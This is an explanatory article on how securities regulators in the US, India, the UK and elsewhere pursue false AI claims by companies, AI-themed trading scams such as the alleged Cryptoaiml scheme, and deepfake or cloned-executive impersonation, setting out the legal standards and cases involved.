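# How securities regulators enforce against AI-generated impersonation, false AI claims and AI-generated investment advice

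## What securities regulators police and where AI enters

A securities regulator is a public authority that oversees the markets in shares, bonds, investment funds and similar assets. It decides which firms may sell investments or advise on them, sets what companies must tell investors, and pursues those who cheat investors. Most of its rules are decades older than modern AI, but since 2024 regulators have applied them to three kinds of conduct that involve AI. Some firms falsely tell investors that they use AI, or exaggerate what it can do. Some fraudsters use AI to pose as a real executive or invent an adviser. And some investment recommendations now come from software with no human author, which leaves open who is responsible for them.

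### Three legal tools

Anyone who wants to advise the public on investments for pay, trade on behalf of clients or run a fund generally needs the regulator's permission first, and the regulator can later inspect their records and withdraw that permission. Lawyers call the boundary between activities that need permission and those that do not the regulatory perimeter. A newspaper columnist who writes that bank shares look cheap normally does not need permission, but someone who tells a paying client to buy shares in a particular bank normally does. In the United Kingdom the perimeter also covers financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements to invest made in the course of business. Only an authorised firm may issue or approve one, unless an exemption applies.

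A regulator can use this tool against an AI scheme without determining whether the AI works or exists, because such orders usually rest on a missing licence. In September 2026 the Philippine Securities and Exchange Commission ordered three schemes to stop soliciting money from the public, including a website that promoted AI-assisted stock trading, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SEC shuts down online investment offers tied to AI trading, social media* (2026).

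The public can also check whether someone is authorised. In *CSA encourages informed investing and fraud prevention during Investor Education Month* (2026), the Canadian Securities Administrators, which bring together the provincial and territorial regulators, warned that AI can help people make convincing misleading content. They urged investors to look up every adviser, firm, robo-adviser (a service that manages portfolios by algorithm) and crypto platform in the national register. This is sound advice, but finding a professional's name in the register does not confirm that whoever uses that name in a chat group is that person.

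The ban on fraud and misleading statements applies to people both inside and outside the regulatory perimeter. In the United States, it comes mainly from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the regulator wrote under that section. The rule forbids deceptive schemes, untrue statements of important facts and misleading half-truths, all "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". Section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids investment advisers to defraud their clients, whether or not the advisers are registered. Neither provision mentions technology, so the same wording covers a lie about a trading algorithm and a lie about a gold mine.

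Disclosure rules require companies and advisers to disclose information about themselves whether or not anyone suspects them of lying. A company that offers securities to the public must publish a prospectus, a listed company must regularly report its results and risks, and a registered American adviser must file a form describing its business, fees and conflicts of interest. These documents help honest investors and also put a company's claims in writing, so that a false one can later support a fraud charge. But regulators mostly receive the documents without vouching for them. For example, an American issuer that sells securities under certain exemptions from full registration files a short notice, Form D, which the regulator does not approve. Fraudsters exploit this by presenting filings as approvals.

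### What the SEC, SEBI and the FCA can do alone

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934, is a civil agency that can pursue penalties in two ways. It can issue its own order in an administrative proceeding, or bring a civil action in federal court, where a judge or jury decides. The SEC's *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release* (2026) classifies the cases of fiscal year 2025 this way, listing one against Thrivent Investment Management as an administrative proceeding and one against the trading firm Cumberland DRW as a civil injunctive action.

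The administrative route works best on firms that hold a registration and agree to settle. On 22 September 2026, for example, the SEC censured the broker OTC Link and ordered it to pay $575,000 over lapses in its systems controls (Newsfile, *SEC Press Digest*, 2026). From fiscal year 2022 to early fiscal year 2025, the SEC imposed $2.3 billion in settled proceedings on firms that had failed to preserve staff messages. The present Commission regards that campaign as a poor use of its resources.

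If a defendant contests a securities fraud case in which the SEC seeks civil penalties, the agency must go to court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that defendants in such cases have a right to a jury, which the agency's own tribunal cannot provide. The SEC also needs a court to freeze a suspect's assets or issue an injunction. It can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days on its own authority. It cannot bring criminal charges, which are the responsibility of the Department of Justice.

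The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) can do much more without a judge. Under the SEBI Act of 1992, it registers brokers, investment advisers and research analysts. Its own officials can also fine offenders, bar them from the market and make them give up unlawful gains. If SEBI sees urgent danger to investors, it can issue an interim order before hearing the other side. The target can appeal to a specialist body, the Securities Appellate Tribunal, and then to the Supreme Court. SEBI does need a judge's approval to search premises and seize records, and only a criminal court, acting on a complaint from SEBI, can imprison an offender.

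Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has supervised financial firms under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 since 2013. It can grant and withdraw authorisation, fine firms and individuals, and ban people from working in the industry without going to court, though they can challenge its decisions before a tribunal. It must go to court to get an injunction against an unauthorised seller or an order to repay investors. Unauthorised business and unlawful financial promotions are crimes, and in England the FCA, unlike the SEC, can bring criminal charges itself.

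All three are sector regulators, each responsible for a single industry. A horizontal AI law instead sets rules for AI across every industry. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which places duties on those who build AI systems and those who use them professionally, whether in banking, hiring or medicine. The SEC, SEBI and the FCA act on what someone did to an investor or a market, whether or not AI played a part. A horizontal law generally applies when someone has built or used an AI system, so little of it would apply to a swindler who only pretends to have one.

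### SEC v. Cryptoaiml

On 29 September 2026, the SEC filed a case in federal court in Manhattan that involves several kinds of alleged deceit. It alleges that the defendants, Cryptoaiml Ltd. and Cryptoaiml Capital Foundation, which it describes as shell entities, took about $12.5 million from more than 300 retail investors across the United States between August 2024 and March 2025. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint in detail. No court had ruled on the merits when that account appeared on 1 October, so everything that follows is allegation.

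The scheme began in WhatsApp groups. In one of them, "Citadel AI Community", someone posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, using biographical details copied from the real president's profile on the firm's website. An "assistant" in the chat told members that she came from Miami and had a Harvard degree. In another group, the operators posed as an adviser affiliated with the brokerage Raymond James. Neither firm was involved or had allowed the use of its name.

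The groups offered trading signals (prompts to buy or sell) that the operators claimed were generated by AI with a "98% accuracy rate". They told VIP members that Citadel Securities would bear up to 90% of their trading risk and that the team would compensate any loss. Other participants posed as fellow investors and posted about their gains (Claims Journal, *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says*, 2026). According to the SEC, newcomers could not rely on the Citadel Securities name, the accuracy figure or the reported gains.

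The defendants used government filings to make their platform look official. Within 14 days of incorporating, they filed a Form D with the SEC and registered as a money services business (MSB) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury unit that fights money laundering. Their website displayed both filings and called the platform "certified by the SEC as well as the MSB". Anyone who knew the field should have noticed the error, because an MSB is a type of company that certifies nobody. The Form D named James Peat as executive officer, director and promoter. The SEC says that he does not appear to exist and that someone forged the notarisation of his signature. Using false filings to appear legitimate is common enough that the agency sued 38 supposed advisers over it in August 2026, according to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026).

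Investors who opened accounts saw their balances grow on a dashboard, but according to the SEC, no trading took place and the profits were invented. The operators pressed investors to sell shares in their brokerage accounts and retirement plans to pay for crypto trades, and some investors cashed in employee stock options. These sales probably matter legally because Rule 10b-5 covers only fraud connected with buying or selling a security. Ordinary shares are plainly securities, but many crypto assets may not be.

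When investors tried to withdraw, the operators told them their accounts were "locked" or "frozen" and demanded more money to release them. The SEC traced $11,998,455 in crypto assets through four main wallets and out of the country. It traced another $513,577 in ordinary currency through the bank accounts of third parties, which the operators had called "market makers" or "cooperative suppliers". Crypto made up about 96% of the $12.51 million total. The average loss would be nearly $42,000 for 300 victims, and somewhat less if there were well over 300.

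The SEC charged both entities with securities fraud under Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, and with adviser fraud under Section 206. It is asking a judge to permanently prohibit further violations, order both entities to hand back their gains with interest and pay civil penalties, and bar them from ever advising on investments or working with an adviser. These remedies would hurt an established firm much more than a shell company, which has no licence or reputation to lose. The SEC named no individual defendant, and said in its announcement, carried by Newsfile, that the entities were "likely operated by individuals located overseas".

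That announcement also covered a companion suit, filed the same day in the same court, against TSAI Pro Ltd. and affiliated entities. Customers allegedly paid to rent bots that would supposedly use AI to trade for them. They lost more than $2.5 million, and again, according to the SEC, no trading took place. IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026) reports a combined loss of at least $15.3 million in the two cases. The SEC did not accuse WhatsApp of wrongdoing in either case.

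### AI as bait and AI as tool

Reports of such cases tend to use "AI fraud" for three things that the law treats differently. If the SEC is right, the 98% figure is a false claim about AI. Regulators and lawyers use the term "AI-washing" for false or misleading claims to investors about using AI or about what it can do. A fraud case over such a claim depends on whether the statement was false and whether it mattered to investors.

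The supposed president of Citadel Securities is a false person, specifically a cloned executive, meaning a real company leader or adviser whose face, voice or identity someone copies to deceive others, with or without AI. James Peat was also a false person, but he was not based on a real one. A real executive can notice the copy, complain and issue a denial, whereas an invented person has no real counterpart who could do so.

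The operators presented the trading signals as the work of an AI system. If that was true, the signals were synthetic advice, meaning investment recommendations that an AI system writes or speaks. It is unclear whether AI produced them, but the SEC's theory does not depend on it. By charging adviser fraud, the agency treats the entities that ran the groups as the advisers, whatever generated the tips. Synthetic advice does not have to involve a fake person or a false claim. A licensed firm could offer it under its own name, with honest figures, and the remaining questions would be about its quality and who is responsible for it.

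In any of these, fraudsters can use AI as bait, attracting money with its promise, or as a tool to create the deception. The SEC alleges that Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro used it as bait. Copying a biography from a company website doesn't require AI, and Romero's account of the complaint mentions copied text, invented staff and fake dashboards but no deepfake (an AI-made video, image or audio clip that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not). According to Claims Journal, the SEC presented the two schemes as high-tech versions of old-fashioned scams.

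Impersonation was already common in cases that made no mention of AI. The SEC (2024) charged three residents of Nigeria with building websites, starting in 2019 or earlier, that impersonated nearly two dozen real brokers and advisers. It alleged that they stole more than $2.9 million from at least 28 investors. A fake website for a real broker needs a photograph, a name and a registration number, and public registers list the name and number.

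AI appears both as a selling point and as an alleged means of deception in a suit the SEC filed in Colorado in 2025. The defendants in the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) include Morocoin Tech and two entities that advertise AI in their names, AI Wealth and AI Investment Education Foundation. The alleged method was similar to Cryptoaiml's, with "investment clubs" on WhatsApp, and investors allegedly lost more than $14 million. Many of the social media ads that led people to the clubs used deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals, according to The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million*.

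The difference between Morocoin and Cryptoaiml hardly matters under the fraud ban. An investor who trusts a false president is wronged in the same way whether the impostor generated a video or copied and pasted material, and the SEC need not prove which. The difference matters much more for deepfake labelling rules and detection software, which can only address AI used as a tool. It also matters when estimating how much harm AI has added to investment fraud. Totals that include cases like Cryptoaiml can mislead, because the alleged losses reflect the appeal of the word "AI" to investors and are little evidence of what the technology can fake. The operators may also have used AI behind the scenes, since a language model could keep many chats going at once in fluent English, but the charges do not depend on whether they did.

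## AI-washing: false claims about using AI

Most AI-washing cases concern real companies with staff, customers and software that told investors the software could do more than it could, unlike Cryptoaiml, whose operators allegedly had no product at all. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerated environmental claims, according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. No American statute uses it, and the SEC applied its general fraud rules to exaggerated claims about technology well before the AI boom. In 2018 it charged the blood-testing company Theranos, whose analyser could run only a few of the tests described to investors. In 2021 the truck maker Nikola paid $125 million to settle charges over claims that included a film of a truck that appeared to be driving along a road but was rolling down a slope.

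### What the SEC has to prove

An AI-washing case needs a statement that reached investors, such as a sentence in a filing, a slide or a figure in an email. A staged product demonstration can also count, because the fraud rules cover deceptive schemes too. Besides Rule 10b-5 and Section 206 of the Advisers Act, the SEC can use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers offers and sales of securities. All three provisions concern investing, so if a company exaggerates its AI only to shoppers, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, mainly handles the matter. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the SEC's concern as investor protection and accurate disclosure.

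The statement must also be false, or misleading because it omits something the listener needs to understand it. American securities law has no general definition of AI, which could have made falsity hard to prove, because a defendant might argue that a simple statistical formula counts as AI. The SEC has mostly avoided that argument by bringing cases over claims that can be checked, such as the share of orders that software completed without a person.

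The false part must be material, which under the Supreme Court's test means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding what to do. The SEC does not have to show that anyone believed the claim or lost money because of it, whereas private investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 generally have to show both.

The rules differ most on the speaker's state of mind. Section 10(b), the basis for Rule 10b-5, forbids any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance". In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court read those words as describing deliberate conduct, so carelessness is not enough. Lower courts also accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger of misleading people so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it.

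Other provisions require only negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care that a statement is true. Section 17(a)(2) forbids obtaining money "by means of any untrue statement" of a material fact. Because that wording doesn't mention the speaker's intent, the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough. Negligence also suffices under Section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, which covers any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client, as the law firm Stradley Ronon notes. Advisers also owe their clients loyalty and care, which is a policy reason to be strict with them. In 1963, the Supreme Court held that the SEC could act against an adviser's undisclosed conflict of interest without proving that he meant any harm.

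Suppose that, because an engineer once said a neural network was coming, a marketing manager writes that one already picks a fund's shares. If the manager never checked, he was probably negligent. If he had read a message from the engineer saying the network did not work, the SEC could argue recklessness or intent.

| Provision | What it forbids | State of mind | Can investors sue for damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
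| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Deception connected with buying or selling a security | Intent or recklessness | Yes |
| Section 17(a)(1) | A scheme to defraud in an offer or sale | Intent or recklessness | No, in most courts |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Obtaining money through untrue statements; practices that operate as a fraud on buyers | Negligence | No, in most courts |
| Section 206(1) | An adviser's scheme to defraud a client | Intent or recklessness | No |
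| Section 206(2) | An adviser's practice that operates as a fraud on a client | Negligence | No |

### Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". It had no such capability, according to the SEC (2024). Global Predictions, of San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC alleged that neither firm had developed the AI it promised, according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024).

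Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC also censured both firms and ordered them to commit no further violations, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. It charged them under the Advisers Act, including the Marketing Rule, which bars registered advisers from publishing advertisements that contain an untrue statement of material fact. The Global Predictions penalty covered more than false AI claims, because the firm had also falsely advertised tax-loss harvesting (selling losing investments to cut a client's tax bill) and put an improper limit on its liability in its contracts.

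The best-documented case is Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company once listed on Nasdaq that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled SEC order, describes in unusual detail what the company claimed and what its staff knew. From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit in commercial service ran on speech recognition that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated, while Presto's filings referred to "our technology". In September 2022 Presto began installing its own system, and it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The software transcribed the customer's speech, but agents in the Philippines, India and elsewhere read the text and typed in every order. A better version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed an agent for about 70% of orders.

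Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, which counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by the agents abroad. In December 2023, by then aware of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed that restaurants using its own technology had an average non-intervention rate of 85%, but that agents had to step in on 100% of orders at most of those locations.

To show that this was material, the SEC relied on market professionals. One analyst who covered the stock had understood the rates to exclude any human involvement. In December 2022, an asset manager had warned Presto that investors would be very unlikely to invest if they learned only in conversation that it had a single commercial deployment and no patented technology.

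In January 2023, a Presto executive complained that the company was quoting accuracy above 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". This message could have supported a charge of recklessness, but the SEC chose Section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence, and added charges over inaccurate reports and missing disclosure controls. It imposed no penalty after considering the company's poor finances, cooperation and corrections. It named no executive as a defendant.

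### Nate and the criminal cases

The SEC (2025) alleges that Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, raised more than $42 million for a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on retailers' websites. When an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to step in, Saniger allegedly answered that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. According to the SEC, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing virtually all orders by hand at that time. Saniger is contesting the charges.

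The SEC also alleges that Saniger staged the evidence. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and they received a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders staff were to complete promptly. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month. A year later the technology news site The Information cast doubt on the AI, the next funding round failed, and Nate shut down in January 2023.

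In April 2025, prosecutors in Manhattan indicted Saniger for securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. The Justice Department's announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, focuses on Nate's claim to have proprietary AI. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the indictment, Saniger had bought the technology from a third party and it could never complete purchases consistently. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) lists remedies that include a ban on serving as an officer or director, repayment of gains and civil penalties.

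Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel says his is the first case over AI claims to move towards trial rather than settle, which would make it the first real test of the government's theory. Both proceedings were still at an early stage in mid-2026, partly because the SEC had to serve him with its complaint in Spain. The SEC sued under both Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a), so a jury that doubts Saniger meant to deceive anyone could still find him negligent.

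The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a prison sentence of a year and a day. Kubient's flotation documents credited its AI product with preventing about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. Prosecutors described the criminal case as accounting fraud, so it is only partial evidence that a false AI claim alone can lead to prison.

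### The cases of 2026

In August 2026 the SEC settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that ran an online marketplace for AI models, and its founder, Archil Cheishvili. They had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), they projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have as many as 25 partnerships and a waitlist of customers. The SEC alleged that the marketplace remained in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable, that the partnerships were unenforceable and that no waitlist existed. It charged negligence under Section 17(a)(2). Without admitting the allegations, Cheishvili agreed, subject to court approval, to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000 plus interest, which is about 1% of what investors put in.

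GenesisAI is a borderline case of AI-washing, since the alleged falsehoods concerned money and customers more than what its AI could do. The prosecution of iLearningEngines, which claimed to sell AI-driven automation to businesses, falls outside the definition because the alleged fraud was inventing sales, which would be fraudulent whatever the company sold. Prosecutors allege that the company fabricated at least 90% of its reported revenue, which was about $421 million for 2023, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026).

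Other 2026 cases resemble Cryptoaiml. In May the SEC sued a Texas resident who allegedly raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising that AI bots would trade crypto assets for them. He allegedly spent at least $6.2 million on himself and about $5.5 million on Ponzi-like payments, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Other defendants were sham advisers that filed false registration forms, such as the firm in the SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026).

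The SEC is bringing fewer cases of every kind. It brought 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), down from 456 the year before, already the lowest total in about 20 years. Gibson Dunn reports that successive enforcement directors have put fraud ahead of technical violations, and that one said in March 2026 that the agency was not looking for honest mistakes that a firm corrects. Under that policy, schemes like the one alleged at Nate remain a priority, but a firm may now avoid charges over a careless marketing page that would have led to them in 2024. The GenesisAI case suggests that the agency will still charge negligence when thousands of small investors are involved.

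### Four claims that test the definition

Few companies train large models themselves, and a company can honestly call its product AI-powered when it buys the AI from someone else. Presto's mistake was to let investors think it owned the technology. One press release said Presto had developed the product in partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC found this inadequate because it did not reveal how far Presto relied on its supplier. Ownership matters to investors because a supplier can end the agreement. An investment bank asked Presto whether it could keep serving its largest customer if that happened. On this reasoning, a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model commits AI-washing if it tells investors the model is its own, but probably does not if it only calls the chatbot "our assistant".

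Many honest AI products rely on people to label data, check outputs and handle unusual requests. Presto got into trouble for claiming to have eliminated human order taking, and for using a rate whose name concealed how the company calculated it. After the news report, Saniger allegedly told people that humans at Nate dealt only with tasks such as payment risks, data labelling and "edge cases". If that had been true, he would have had a good defence. Cases where software does perhaps 60% of the work are harder. A sensible test is whether the share would change an investor's view of the business. The share can matter because software can serve a million more customers at little extra cost, whereas a company that pays someone to type in each order has to hire as it grows.

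When a feature is still planned, it matters a great deal whether a company says it already works. Nate's engineers were apparently trying to build working AI. The SEC objects to the pitch documents' description of neural networks already making purchases, not to the attempt or its failure. Later, Nate did automate many orders, but with bots, and Saniger had told investors in his slides that bots crashed whenever a shop changed its website. GenesisAI, by contrast, told investors in October 2021 that it had a "beta version" running with 23 models, according to the SEC's complaint. "Beta" means that a product is unfinished, and the settlement was based on the company's claims about revenue and demand.

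Vague praise is the hardest of these to classify. American courts treat some sales talk as "puffery", too general for a reasonable investor to rely on and therefore immaterial. "World-class AI" probably qualifies. "AI-powered" is more specific, because it implies that the product uses some AI. If it uses none, the phrase is false, and the SEC treated Global Predictions' claim of "AI-driven forecasts" as false. If the only AI is a chatbot on the help page, the phrase is literally true but may mislead people about the main product. The claim's importance to the business also matters. Opendoor, an American company that buys homes, used a supposedly AI-powered algorithm to decide how much to offer for them, and shareholders alleged that its offering documents were false, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Pricing was central to Opendoor's business, so a claim about the algorithm is hard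 to dismiss as puffery.

### Silence, half-truths and forecasts

A company that says nothing about its AI problems is in a different legal position from one that boasts about its AI. The difference comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, did not tell investors that a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened the business. Its share price fell when it revealed that demand for storage had dropped. Investors argued that the silence was fraud because an SEC rule requires companies to discuss known trends of this kind. The Court unanimously held that a pure omission, where the company has said nothing on the subject, cannot support a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Investors can still sue under that part over a half-truth,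 which is a statement that misleads because it leaves out important facts.

If an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects many claims and the company never mentions the system, its shareholders can't sue over the silence under that part of the rule. The Court left open whether they could rely on the parts that cover schemes. The SEC can still enforce the disclosure requirement itself, and Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over required facts omitted from a registration statement. If the insurer tells investors that its AI handles claims accurately, that statement is at best a half-truth. Warnings can also mislead investors. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be liable for presenting a security risk as hypothetical when it had already discovered the flaw. The same reasoning would apply to a company that warns that AI errors "could"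 hurt its business when they already have.

Forecasts get more legal protection than statements about the present. Under a 1995 statute, investors who sue a listed company over a forecast generally lose if the company attached meaningful, specific warnings to it, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The statute does not protect forecasts made in initial public offerings, and it does not apply to cases the SEC brings. An SEC rule also protects forecasts in certain filings, but only if the company had a reasonable basis for them and made them in good faith. GenesisAI allegedly had no such basis. So "we expect to automate 95% of orders by next year" may be safe if the company has grounds for it and states the risks, but "we automate 95% of orders" does not get this protection.

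The SEC has no disclosure rule written for AI. In June 2024, staff in its corporate finance division explained how they would apply existing rules to AI claims. They would look at whether a company described its own risks, whether it discussed its current or planned uses of AI, and whether it had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Intelligize's *SEC's AI Stance Holds Steady Under New Leadership* recounts that Erik Gerding, then the division's director, had pointed to a sharp rise in annual reports that mention AI. The staff can still press companies through written comments on their filings, and they did so on AI in 2025, according to Donahue on a securities law blog.

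On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report separately on its effects on internal operations and on consumers where these are material. A company that had to define the term could not easily defend a misleading claim later by arguing that the term is vague. The committee only advises the SEC, so its recommendation is not binding.

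Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reported for Reuters in October 2026 that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures while investors worried about an AI bubble and about circular deals, in which companies may fund their own customers. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency's main concern was accurate disclosure of material information. He named no company or deal, and EconoTimes points out that Reuters did not link any particular transaction to the SEC's scrutiny. Woodcock also said that AI could make scams cheaper to create and easier to produce at scale. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, SEC lawyers are watching for fraud that uses AI to dupe people on social media and for fraud in which companies misdescribe their own use of AI.

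If circular deals lead to cases, many will probably resemble iLearningEngines more than Delphia. An AI company whose supplier finances its customers may have AI that works as claimed, and the dispute would then be about whether investors understood where the revenue came from.

### Shareholder suits

Investors also sue companies directly, usually in class actions on behalf of everyone who bought the shares in a certain period. They filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Quinn Emanuel, and Holland & Knight reports several more in 2026. Not all of these suits allege AI-washing. Shareholders have a harder task than the SEC because they must set out facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand the company's internal documents. For example, a federal court dismissed a shareholder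 suit over iLearningEngines' reported revenue, partly because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged intent, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), which defended the former chief executive. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot refile the suit. Less than three weeks after the firm announced the result on 27 March, a grand jury indicted the former chief executive for allegedly inflating the revenue. Prosecutors can subpoena emails and bank records before they file charges, whereas the shareholders had to rely on public information.

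### The same claim in other countries

All five countries discussed below have rules that could apply if a listed company told investors, as Presto did, that its AI had eliminated human order taking. Some of these rules could cover the claim more easily than American law, but none of the five countries has a well-known case like Delphia or Presto.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, addressed such claims in *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2019), a circular to stock brokers and the firms that hold investors' securities accounts. SEBI warned them that advertising a financial benefit from AI must not amount to misrepresentation. It also required those using AI to file a quarterly form stating what they have claimed about the system, how it uses AI "as portrayed in the product offering", and whether they built it internally or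 with a supplier. An honest answer to the last question would have exposed a case like Presto's early, but the circular would not have applied to Presto, which was neither a broker nor a keeper of securities accounts. A company of that kind would face SEBI's general fraud regulations of 2003, which define fraud to include misleading conduct "whether in a deceitful manner or not".

The circular defines AI very broadly, including decision trees, systems that use statistical heuristics and anything that adjusts its own settings through feedback. This made sense for SEBI's goal of a full inventory, but it would work less well for policing false claims, because a broker with a basic statistical model could truthfully say that it used AI.

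In the United Kingdom, the FCA requires authorised firms' communications with clients to be fair, clear and not misleading, and it can enforce that rule without proving intent. A case like Delphia would therefore be fairly simple there. A listed company like Presto would come under the market abuse rules, which prohibit spreading information that a person knew, or should have known, was false or misleading. Nate was a private company, so those rules would not have applied to its pitch. But it is a crime to induce someone to invest by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement.

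Canada's standard is close to the American negligence standard. Ontario's Securities Act forbids statements that the speaker knows, or reasonably ought to know, are misleading, if they would significantly affect a security's price. Canadian companies also need a reasonable basis for the forecasts they publish. In a December 2024 staff notice, the Canadian Securities Administrators applied existing securities law to AI and cautioned companies against overstating their use of it.

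Australian law is the strictest of the five. It forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in relation to financial products and services, and the regulator does not even have to prove carelessness. A prediction counts as misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it, so GenesisAI's revenue figures would probably have counted as misleading. The Australian regulator has already used these provisions against greenwashing. In 2024 a court ordered the fund manager Vanguard to pay A$12.9 million over misleading claims about how it screened an "ethically conscious" bond fund. The regulator could easily use the same provisions against a fund that did not use AI as advertised.

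South Korea's Capital Markets Act prohibits using false statements about important matters to gain money or other property in securities trading, and offenders can go to prison. In 2023 the Financial Supervisory Service examined listed companies that had recently added fashionable fields such as AI and batteries to the official list of their activities, and found that more than half had done nothing in the new field. Adding a field to the list is difficult to prosecute as a lie because it describes only an intention. The regulator instead made companies report on the progress of their new businesses in their regular filings.

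## Cloned executives and advisers

Fraudsters copy an executive's identity to take other people's money. The executive and the company have usually done nothing wrong, unlike in AI-washing, where a company lies about itself. Fraudsters can also copy a whole firm.

A clone firm is a fake copy of a licensed company. The FCA uses the term for fraudsters who trade under the name, address and registration number of a firm it has authorised, but give out their own telephone number and website. The operators of Cryptoaiml allegedly copied both a firm, Citadel Securities, and its president. Other fraudsters invent an expert, such as a "professor" with a made-up name. The SEC's *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* warns that the leader of an investment group may be a fraudster impersonating a well-known person, sometimes with a deepfake, or may not exist.

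Looking up a name in the register usually exposes an invented expert but not a cloned adviser, because the real adviser's entry is genuine. The SEC therefore tells investors to contact the professional using the details in the firm's official client summary rather than through the chat.

Few securities rules punish impersonation itself. British law comes closest by making it a crime for an unauthorised person to claim to be authorised. Elsewhere, a regulator usually has to show that the impostor sold something, gave advice or manipulated a price. The rule that applies therefore depends on who believed the impostor and what they did in response.

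### Fakes aimed at investors

On 12 January 2026 BSE Ltd, which runs the Bombay Stock Exchange, warned about a deepfake video in which its chief executive, Sundararaman Ramamurthy, appeared to recommend stocks. According to Rediff's *BSE cautions investors against deepfake video of its CEO* (2026), the exchange does not permit its officials to give stock tips, so any such video must be false. OECD's *BSE Warns Investors About AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Impersonating CEO* (2024) records a similar warning from April 2024. In March 2026 BSE warned that a known fake had "resurfaced multiple times", according to Lokmat Times' *BSE cautions investors against resurfaced deepfake video misusing MD & CEO's identity* (2026).

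By 24 April BSE had counted four incidents in four months. The latest video promised guaranteed returns and urged viewers to join private WhatsApp or Telegram groups, according to New Kerala's *BSE Warns of 4th Deepfake Video of CEO Ramamurthy Offering Stock Tips* (2026). There may have been fewer than four separate videos, because BSE described both the March and April incidents as resurfacings. If so, the exchange's main difficulty is keeping an old fake offline. Ramamurthy told the BBC (*Deepfake attack*) that BSE immediately files a complaint and asks Instagram and other sites to remove the video. Fakes in India have also impersonated the head of the rival National Stock Exchange and the industrialist Mukesh Ambani, according to case studies in Kewlani and Sisodia's *Synthetic Market Abuse* (2026).

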